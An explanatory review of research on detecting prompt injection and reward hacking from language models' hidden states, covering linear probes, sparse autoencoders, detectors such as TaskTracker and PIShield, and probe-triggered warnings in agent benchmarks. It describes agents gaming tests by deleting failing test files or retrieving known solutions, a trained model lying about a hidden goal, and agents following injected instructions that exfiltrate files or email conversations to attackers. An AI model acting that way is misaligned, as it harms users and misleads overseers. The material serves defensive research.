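# Detecting prompt injection and reward hacking through internal model signals

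## What are prompt injection and reward hacking, and what internal signals can be read?

Agents built on large language models browse the web, read email, run code and operate other software on a person's behalf. Prompt injection and reward hacking are two ways an agent can end up doing something other than its job. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user or developer. In reward hacking, which requires no attacker, the model scores well on the measure its trainers or graders use without doing the task it is meant to measure.

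When people catch prompt injection or reward hacking, it is mostly from what the model writes or does. But the model also computes many intermediate numbers to produce each word, and whoever runs the model can record them. Around 2016, researchers began training small classifiers on these numbers to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how this diagnostic tool became a safety monitor.

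### Attacks that come from outside

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on language models by what the attacker controls. Someone who can only type into the chat window can attempt a direct prompt injection. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation. A customer could try to override the developer by typing that those instructions no longer apply and that the bot should print them.

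An indirect prompt injection arrives in outside content, such as a web page, an email or the result that a tool returns, so the attacker needs no access to the chat. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page. The page contains a line telling the agent to send a file named SECRETS.env, a type of file that typically holds passwords and access keys, to the attacker's site. The user may never see the line. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), a job applicant writes in a CV that the software should ignore its instructions and rate this candidate the best fit.

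Greshake (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that prompt injection works because applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. The model receives everything as one long stream of text. Special markers divide the stream into roles (system, user, tool and so on), and by convention the model may use text in the tool role as information but should not follow instructions in it. The model respects this convention only as far as training has taught it to.

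Attackers have started trying prompt injection on the open web, so far without much skill. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page's code that a browser never displays. In 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time, and that rate was for smaller models reading plain text. Google ran a similar search over a public archive of web pages and found pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions for a business, and some commands that would delete every file on the user's machine. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the pages with typical injection phrases were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection, so any detector has to distinguish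 such pages from real attacks.

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, often only when a particular word or phrase (the trigger) appears. NIST describes one method, in which a dataset's publisher distributes a list of web addresses for others to download from, and an attacker buys some of those domains and replaces the pages. A poisoned coding assistant might write sound code for months but insert a security hole whenever the trigger appears in a request.

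Manipulation over a conversation spreads the attack across many messages, so no single message has to look like an attack. NIST's example is Crescendo, which works up to a forbidden request through a series of innocent-looking ones. Someone who wants a recipe for a firebomb might ask about the weapon's history, then about its use in a particular war, then for more detail on the last answer.

### Gaming the measure

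Training rewards proxies. User ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing tests are a proxy for working code, as Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, puts it. A proxy usually agrees with the real aim, until something pushes hard on the proxy. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people, or training, aim at the measure itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap as

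Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

For a prompt x and an output y, r*(x, y) is how well the output serves the designer's real aim, and r̃(x, y) is the reward the model actually receives. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*.

In the standard example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of behaviour, keeps failing. The agent can repair the code or delete the failing test, and r̃ is the same either way because every remaining test passes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". To measure this behaviour, they altered tests to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring code to report that 7 is not a prime number, and told agents to put the written task first. An agent can then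 pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of these altered tasks, which was based on realistic software work.

Reward hacking persists in newer models. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which a second model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software benchmark. Cursor concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

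Reward hacking persists because the model learns it in training. Reinforcement learning runs the model on tasks repeatedly, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that whatever happened in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. If an attempt deletes the test and gets full marks, training reinforces that behavior. The model therefore has the habit before anyone uses it, whereas a prompt injection redirects a model that was doing what its user asked until then. Data poisoning also works through training, but there an attacker chooses what the model learns.

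### What a detector has to work with

Injected text is already in the input when the model starts to respond, so a detector can look for it before the agent has done any harm. Labels for training the detector are also easy to produce, because the experimenters planted the attacks themselves. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) marked a moment as positive if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. That label records exposure (the model was shown the instruction) but not whether there was a breach (the model followed it).

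A reward hack appears in what the model produces, not in its prompt. The same prompt, with the same failing test, can lead the model to fix the code on one run and delete the test on the next, so a detector has to follow the model while it works. Deciding which attempts were hacks also takes effort. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined tests that the agent never saw, language models acting as judges, and a check for edits to the test files, and compared all of these with human review.

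The contrast is imperfect because prompts affect how often a model cheats. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report flawed tests. A reading taken from the prompt might therefore predict the risk of a hack, but it cannot show that one happened.

### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer reads each token's vector, computes an update and adds it on:

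new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream. Most detectors read its values at a given layer and token, which are known as activations or hidden states.

A layer usually has many attention heads, which produce the attention output. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in those proportions, so a word late in the prompt can pick up meaning from words far back. The weights can also serve as a signal. For example, a head at the end of the prompt might put 0.6 of its weight on the user's request and 0.1 on a web page, and the split might reverse once the page contains a command. The feed-forward part, by contrast, transforms each token's vector separately.

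A model processes the entire prompt in one pass, the prefill, before it produces its first output token, and then runs again for each new token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at the end of the prompt can draw on everything before them. Dong and colleagues read the vectors there, next to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. An injection detector can therefore return a score before the agent writes anything or calls a tool. For a reward hack, the relevant vectors mostly belong to tokens the model has generated, so the detector has to keep scoring as they appear.

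### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The most common kind is linear. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it as logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

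score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a toy model's activations have only three numbers, and a probe has weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and bias b = −0.5. A prompt that contains an injection produces activations h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the probe's score is sigmoid(1.0), or about 0.73. A clean prompt produces h = (0.4, 0.6, −1.0), for a sum of 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.6 and a score of about 0.35.

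Training fits the probe's weights to labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. The loss is −log(score) for a positive example and −log(1 − score) for a negative one, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. For a single example, the adjustment is proportional to (label − score) × h. The injected prompt above has label 1 and score 0.73, so the weights move by a small multiple of 0.27 × h, which slightly raises the probe's score for that prompt.

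A probe score of 0.73 means that the activation lies on the same side of the decision boundary as the positive training examples. This procedure separates positive from negative examples by whatever feature distinguishes them, which may not be the presence of an attack.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to make activations legible first. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of a very large menu. One common form computes

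f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the list of feature strengths and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. Training penalises the distance between h and ĥ, and also penalises the total strength of f, which pushes most features to zero. An activation of thousands of numbers might come out as 2.0 of feature 17 plus 0.5 of feature 4,802. Ideally each feature has one meaning, which people guess at by looking at the texts that activate it most. A probe can then take f as its input in place of h, and an analyst can look up which features drove a high score. The price is that ĥ never matches h exactly, and whatever the SAE drops is lost to the probe.

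### Scoring a detector

The usual summary of a probe's performance is AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three injected prompts the scores 0.90, 0.73 and 0.40, and three clean prompts 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The 0.90 and 0.73 are higher than all three clean scores, and the 0.40 is higher than two of them. The injected prompt therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible injected-clean pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

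AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by a hundred would leave it at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off at 0.5 would then never go off. To act on a probe's scores, an operator has to choose a threshold, which determines the true positive rate (the share of real attacks that raise the alarm) and the false positive rate (the share of clean inputs that raise it).

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
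|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.38 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On these six prompts, a threshold of 0.65 is better than 0.50 because it catches as many attacks with no false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch the third attack also flags one of the three clean prompts. Where attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even at a far lower false-alarm rate. A high AUROC also doesn't establish what the probe has detected. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector with an AUC of .998 may not have identified malicious content.

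### Why look inside at all

Monitoring text would be simpler than reading internal signals. Many models now write out a chain of thought, or reasoning before the answer, and a second model can read that along with the actions. But the reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models hints and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using them. It did in well under 20% of cases, and it also left out reward hacks.

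Other evidence is more favorable to text monitoring. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plausibly reconciles the conflicting findings by suggesting that a hack tends to show up in the chain of thought if it takes explicit reasoning to work out, but often doesn't if it is simple. How well text monitors work also depends on the task. Those that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming puzzles, but only 42–65% on larger software projects.

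There are also cases that no reader could classify correctly from the visible text. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that researchers had trained to have hidden goals. Both models deny having a particular goal, but one of them is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe on the activations still told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. This shows that activations can carry information that the transcript lacks. However, the probe was larger than a linear one, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, and deception is a different target from injection or reward hacking.

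Probes also need little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications to a pass that takes billions. In tests where an agent pursued a secret side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues' strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only actions, and those text monitors took orders of magnitude more compute to run. This makes probes attractive as a first filter. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes cascades in which a probe checks every case and passes only the suspicious ones to a reviewer that needs more compute.

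Monitors may gain little from access to the model's original activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an injected instruction. In the injection task, an agent judged a proposed code change that contained an injected instruction to accept it. Some monitors used activations from the model's original run. Others used only a re-run, in which the same model processed a paraphrase of the conversation, the same words in a different layout, or the same conversation with an added system prompt. The monitors with the original run always performed better, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best substitute. Their advantage was larger on examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior.

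Most of the predictive information in these tasks can be recovered by running the model over the text again, so a high score isn't enough to show that activations provide information unavailable elsewhere. Reading activations during the original run still saves compute, because it avoids running the model twice.

Internal monitoring requires access to a model's internals, but customers who use a model over the internet receive only text. The company that runs a closed model can attach a probe, while outside researchers work mostly on models whose weights anyone can download. Dong and colleagues found a possible workaround for injections. They fed transcripts from other agents into Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its probe detected the injected content about as well as each agent's own probe did. This makes sense because the injected text is in the transcript, where any model can process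 it. It is less clear whether a substitute model would work for reward hacking, since it could process a transcript in which an agent deletes a test, for example, but would not have performed the computation that led to the deletion.

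## Do hidden states show that a model has read an injected instruction?

Several groups have trained detectors on hidden states to tell whether the text a model just read contained an instruction its user never gave, not whether the model followed it. The early detectors handled one document at a time. Dong and colleagues then extended this work to agents, which may read a dozen tool results before they finish a job.

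### Comparing activations before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker around a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article. TaskTracker runs the model on the request alone and records the activations at the last token. It then runs the model on the request plus the article, records the activations at the last token again, and subtracts:

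Δ = activations(request + article) − activations(request)

An ordinary article gives the model material to work on but doesn't change its task. If the article includes a line such as "now translate this into French", the model has a second task, and Δ should be different. A linear probe classifies Δ as clean or poisoned. The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, which could be almost anything.

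To strengthen the signal, Abdelnabi and colleagues wrapped both inputs in a template with an instruction to list the requests the model was about to carry out. They read the activations before the model wrote a list. In a smaller test on one model, the probe did equally well without the template.

The training data came from Wikipedia paragraphs with a harmless extra task, such as a trivia question, inserted at the start, middle or end. The test set used longer documents and contained kinds of injection absent from the training data, including malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). On each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. In Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.701 at the first layer to 0.999 at layer 23.

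A control experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues is more informative than those headline scores. They inserted the same question into a paragraph, once as a request to the model and once as ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". In Phi-3 3.8B, a probe at layer 7 barely distinguished the two versions (0.577), but a probe at layer 23 almost always did (0.997). The later layers therefore encode more than the topic of the inserted text. However, the two versions also differed in wording, so the probe may have detected the phrasing of a request.

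It is less clear how the signal relates to what the model does next. A variant of TaskTracker scores each input by the distance between its "before" and "after" states. When Mixtral 8x7B had to summarise chat logs full of other people's requests, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean text. A firm instruction to ignore any requests in the logs reduced the average to 0.54. That suggests the distance tracks which instructions the model treats as applying to it. But injections that the model carried out and injections that it ignored had similar distances, so the detector could not tell whether an injection had succeeded.

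TaskTracker also performed worse on less familiar material. It scored 0.934 on an internal Microsoft test set with long documents, several languages and subtler attacks, while a proprietary text classifier whose training data resembled the test set scored 0.959. Retraining TaskTracker on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

### Looking for an instruction in the document

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the outside text by itself, without the user's request, then reads the residual stream at the last token and applies a logistic regression. Zou and colleagues reasoned that outside text is supposed to be data, so a detector only needs to establish whether it contains an instruction. To pick a layer, they trained a classifier at every layer on 80% of their examples and kept the layer whose classifier was most accurate on the other 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,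 this was layer 14 of 32.

Half of the 20,000 examples were clean texts, either short inputs from an instruction dataset or Wikipedia passages of 100 to 10,000 words. The other half either contained an inserted instruction or consisted entirely of one. On average across the test sets, PIShield raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks.

TaskTracker did far worse in the same comparison, with a false alarm rate of 27.4% and a miss rate of 31.7%. Most of its false alarms came from two sets of very long documents, where it flagged 86% and 71% of clean texts. Zou and colleagues used TaskTracker's released version, which was trained on much shorter passages, so the comparison reflects differences in training data as much as differences between the methods. PIShield is clearly faster, though, taking 0.03 seconds per text compared with TaskTracker's 0.52.

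*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added gradients as a second signal. A gradient measures how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its loss on a particular output. The paper's detector, InstructDetector, feeds the model the outside text, supplies "Sure" as the reply, and computes the gradients that training on this pair would use, without changing the model. "Sure" is a more natural reply to a request than to an encyclopaedia article, so the gradients should differ between them.

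InstructDetector takes the gradients of the attention weights at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compresses them to the size of a hidden state. It then joins them to the last token's hidden state from the same layer, and a small neural network classifies the result. Trained on only 200 examples, it was 99.60% accurate on new examples of the same kind and 96.90% accurate on news articles with unfamiliar instructions.

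The gradients contributed little. Hidden states alone gave 99.30% and 96.20%, and they don't require the backward pass through the model that gradients do.

Wen and colleagues also used the detector to filter a benchmark of injection attacks, discarding every document it flagged. The attacks' success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 33.57% to 0.12%. That number means little without the detector's accuracy on clean text, because a filter that discarded every document would reduce the success rate to 0%.

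PIShield and InstructDetector both treat an instruction in outside text as a sign of attack. This works for Wikipedia articles, which rarely contain instructions, but is a poor fit for email, which often contains requests. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions may cause false alarms.

### Following an agent through its tool results

Dong and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four settings for agents: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email, calendar and files. Some of the agent's tools return data that contains the attacker's text.

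The team combined the four settings with four system prompts and six attack templates. The simplest template puts "TODO:" in front of the attacker's goal. A more elaborate one is a message made to look like it comes from the user, with instructions to do the attacker's task first. One template doesn't apply to the office setting, which leaves 92 combinations. For most models, the team planned about 61,600 runs.

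Each turn at which the agent is about to respond counts as one example. It is labeled positive if the latest tool result contains an injection and negative otherwise. Suppose an agent paying a bill opens the bill's file, which contains an injection, so the next turn is positive. If the agent then sends the payment and receives a confirmation, the turn after that is negative, even though the injected text is still in the conversation.

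Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on 8 of the 92 combinations. Those 8 covered the Slack and office settings, two attack templates and two system prompts. The strictest held-out test used 16 combinations in which the setting, the template and the system prompt were all new.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC on the strict test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
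| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 | 13.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 | 12.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.949 | 0.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.977 | 1.5% |

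An appendix gives 0.960 for Kimi-K3, for which the team collected only about a quarter as many runs. The scores lie between 0.934 and 0.979, while probes with random weights averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Model size and how often attacks succeeded made no obvious difference. The probe for GLM-5.2 reached 0.944 even after training on a single combination. Small neural networks did worse than linear probes on new combinations. The Qwen3-8B probe also transferred to other benchmarks and to Chinese, and probes on two models still worked on attacks rewritten to be more effective.

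The best layer follows no pattern across models. It is near the first layer in Qwen3.5-9B and near the last in Kimi-K3. Dong and colleagues chose it using scores from the strict test itself, so the table shows the strongest signal at any layer rather than what an operator would get.

The choice of layer hardly matters for some models, but it does for others. In a comparison of token positions, the probes for Qwen3-8B averaged 0.948 across all layers at one position, against 0.976 at the best layer. At the same position in Qwen3.5-9B, the average was 0.718 and the best was 0.926. Nearly all of those Qwen3.5-9B probes had scored very well on their training data, so an operator couldn't tell from the training scores that most of them transfer badly. The team recommends choosing the layer using a small, separate set of labelled attacks.

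The signal is strongest around the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written anything. The best probe for Qwen3-8B scored about 0.98 there, 0.935 after the model had finished its reasoning, and 0.794 after it had written a tool call. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar decline, to 0.837 after reasoning and 0.712 after the tool call. A probe trained at one token near the marker often did worse at the next, so the signal is not a single fixed direction shared by all the tokens there.

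Dong and colleagues also tried other labels on Qwen3-8B. A single hidden state was most informative about what the model had just read. Probes for an injection in the latest tool result scored 0.959 to 0.976 across the held-out tests, compared with 0.874 to 0.932 for an injection anywhere in the conversation so far and 0.825 to 0.891 for whether the attack would eventually succeed.

### The same moment without the injection

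A probe's high score on new AgentDojo settings is weaker evidence than usual that it has learned something general, because the settings have a lot in common. Injections appear at predictable points in a run, and they usually make the tool result longer.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) re-ran the method of Dong and colleagues on six open models and tested how well these regularities alone could detect injections. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text, using no activations. On applications not in its training data, it still reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, close to the probes' scores. The strict test of Dong and colleagues changes the application, the template and the system prompt, but it can't reveal this shortcut because the same regularities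 appear throughout the benchmark.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injected text. The probes still ranked the attack higher most of the time, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. The seven-number classifier scored only 0.65 to 0.75. So the activations do reflect the injection itself, though the standard scores overstate how clearly. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the probes also raised false alarms on a median of 80% of the clean twins in familiar applications and 70% in new ones.

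This seems to come from flawed training data more than from a lack of information in the model. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training examples and switched to a more constrained classifier, the median AUROC against clean twins rose to 0.98 in familiar applications.

The best detector can also differ from one model to another. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted several detectors to prompts that put a trusted task before outside content, then tested them on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts. The exposure probe of Dong and colleagues scored 0.836 on a recent Qwen model and 0.683 on a recent Gemma model, while PIShield scored 0.793 on Qwen and 0.935 on Gemma. Neither detector was running as designed, since PIShield normally reads only the outside text and the exposure probe was built for agents with many turns.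 Still, an operator who chose a detector by its published score could easily have chosen the wrong one for their model.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

A model may still follow an injected instruction when its hidden states register the injection. The probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.976, yet the attacks on that model succeeded 24% of the time. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap and looked for its cause in two places.

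They first asked when in training the signal appears. They replayed the agents' transcripts as plain text through the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and trained new probes. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The new probes scored 0.964 and 0.945 on the strict test. This suggests that the signal exists before a model learns to follow instructions, and that later training does not reliably connect it to safe behaviour.

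Results from the earlier detectors suggest the opposite. Zou and colleagues found no layer in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at which PIShield worked well. Wen and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 99.60% with the instruction-trained version to 73.95% with the base version. They concluded that instructions can be detected from a model's internals only if the model responds to instructions.

The tests differ in their inputs as well as in the model family. PIShield and InstructDetector were tested on finding an instruction inside an isolated document, whereas Dong and colleagues applied their probes to whole agent conversations. A base model could plausibly encode how far a conversation has progressed and how long the last message was, and Kale and Vishwanath showed how much those two facts help to detect attacks on AgentDojo. Nobody has yet compared a base model's activations on attacks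 with its activations on matched clean versions, which would help to settle the question.

The second place was the model's written reasoning. From Qwen3-8B's runs on two of the hardest combinations, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which an injection was present and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 acted as judge. It saw only the reasoning and the action at that turn, and sorted them as follows:

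| What happened at the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but there was no successful defence | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning never discussed the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| The reasoning rejected the injection and the action was safe | 140 | 22.1% |

In the largest group, nearly half of the turns, the model wrote that something was wrong with the tool result but did not act on this, and in some cases it carried out the attacker's task. A monitor that only checked whether the reasoning mentioned an injection would have counted these turns as successes.

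When the model rejected the injection and acted safely, the attack failed in the end 92.9% of the time. But such turns accounted for only 47.8% of the failed attacks. Many attacks fail for more ordinary reasons, and an attack can still fail even when the model doesn't discuss risk in a turn.

Medical models show a similar pattern. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless patient cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points. The size of that gap means little because AUROC and the share of hazards caught are different measures, but the answers clearly missed many hazards that the probe could detect.

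*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tested injections in a medical setting, using a method that describes Gemma-3's internal state in words. One injection was an instruction to give bland reassurance and leave out signs of disease. A judge who couldn't see the input spotted the manipulation in 49 of 50 cases when reading the description of the internal state, and in 2 of 50 when reading the answer. The attack was designed to make the answer look innocent, so the low score for the answer was expected, and the high score for the internal state is more informative.

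"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for any of this, because a probe is an outside classifier and can extract a fact from the activations even if the model doesn't use it. The 298 turns are better evidence for a gap, because in those turns the model stated the risk in its own reasoning.

### Using the probe to trigger a warning

Dong and colleagues built a defence on the idea that the model needs help turning the signal into action. It works at each turn as follows:

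1. The model processes the conversation, including the latest tool result, and the probe computes a score before the model writes anything.
2. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the agent carries on as usual.
3. If the score is above 0.5, the system writes the first few sentences of the model's reasoning for it. They state that the model has just seen untrusted content that may contain an injected task, that it must not carry out any task from that content, and that it will return to the user's request and take only the facts it needs.
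4. The model continues its reasoning from there and chooses an action.
5. The warning stays on for the next three turns, in case the injection has a delayed effect.

The defence leaves the model's weights and tools unchanged. The team tested it on the eight hardest attack combinations from the banking and travel settings, with 3,408 attack runs per model. They also measured how often the agent still completed ordinary tasks when there was no attack. They compared the defence with an always-on version, which inserted the same warning at every turn, and a simpler defence, which added a safety reminder to every tool result. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks completed.

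| Model | No defence | Reminder in tool results | Always-on warning | Probe-triggered warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
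| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The always-on warning stops attacks about as well as the probe-triggered one. The protection therefore comes from the warning, and the probe's contribution is to keep the warning out of the way when there is nothing to warn about. That contribution is large. On Qwen3-8B, the always-on version cut completed tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%, while the probe-triggered version left them at 69.1%. (The apparent improvement over no defence is within the noise for 291 runs.)

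On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, a plain reminder in each tool result worked practically as well as the probe, and the reminder needs no access to activations. The probe is more useful on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-oss-20B, where 7.6% to 18.2% of attacks still got through with the reminder.

These results are a little hard to reconcile with the false alarms that Kale and Vishwanath measured at the same threshold. Clean twins cover only the moments at which an attack would have arrived, so a probe can flag most of them and still flag nothing for much of a run. A false alarm here also does limited damage, because the agent gets an unnecessary warning and continues with the user's task, whereas a system that blocked every flagged tool result would stop the task.

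Dong and colleagues examined the cases in which the warning appeared but the attack still worked, which numbered 108 across 4,260 runs on Qwen3-8B at various thresholds. In one, a user had asked for a well-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. After the warning, the model restated the request, compared the restaurants, picked the right one and wrote that it would give the user the details. This reasoning contained no errors, but the model then called the email tool and sent the conversation to the attacker's address, which didn't follow from anything it had written.

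### What the probes seem to represent

A probe's weights are thousands of numbers, so nobody can tell what it responds to by reading them. Dong and colleagues instead wrote 128 candidate explanations, 96 about injections and 32 unrelated controls, and checked which best matched the probe's behaviour.

To find out whether a model accepts a given statement, they add a short multiple-choice question at the start of its reasoning. Option A affirms the statement and option B denies it. They record the probability that the model assigns to the affirming option, then swap the options and repeat, because models tend to favour one letter. The average of the two is the model's belief in the statement. The explanation's score is then

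score = √(α × γ)

Here α measures how strongly the belief's ranking of the examples correlates with the probe's, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical or exactly reversed order). The other factor, γ, measures how well the belief alone predicts exposure, and equals 2 × (AUROC − 0.5), or 0 if the AUROC is below 0.5. An explanation scores well only if both factors are high.

For Qwen3-8B, the best explanation was the belief "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." It predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.947, so γ was 0.894. Its agreement with the probe was lower, at 0.421, and its score was 0.613.

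The obvious candidate, "Prompt-injection risk is present", did not rank first for any of the eight models. It ranked third for GPT-oss-20B, fourth for three others and 87th for Gemma-4-31B. More specific statements ranked higher. The top-ranked statement for GPT-oss-20B was that a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions, and for Qwen3.5-9B it was that the input is an attempt to extract the model's own instructions.

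For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the top explanation concerned the model's own next step, either that injected text might be influencing its planned response or that it was about to follow that text. Attacks on these three models also succeeded least often, 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the rest. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model resists better when it links the injection to its own plans. But eight models are a small sample, and Qwen3.5-2B doesn't fit the pattern. Attacks on it succeeded only 3.0% of the time, almost the same as for Gemma-4-31B, yet its top explanation was that untrusted content was addressing the assistant.

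Qwen3.5-2B's probe had the highest AUROC of all, 0.979, but none of the injection-related statements predicted exposure with an AUROC above 0.753. Dong and colleagues think that the model may be too small to represent these concepts well or to answer the questions reliably. The probe may also have relied heavily on position and length, which would explain why it scored well when the statements did not.

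A more basic limit of the method is that asking the model about injections introduces the topic, so the answer shows what the model can infer when asked, which may not be what the probe detected. The ranking can also include only explanations that someone thought to write down.

Even so, the best-fitting explanation for Qwen3-8B, that the probe responds to directives in tool results, agrees with what Kale and Vishwanath found using a different method. They replaced injections with harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop. In familiar applications, the standard probes flagged a median of 90% of these instructions. A probe that responds to directives would flag them and would also catch most attacks.

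## Which signals show that the model will obey the injection?

A model can read an injected instruction and still do what its user asked. A detector that is good at spotting when a model has read an injection can be poor at predicting whether the model will obey it, because the injections that are easiest to notice are often the easiest to refuse.

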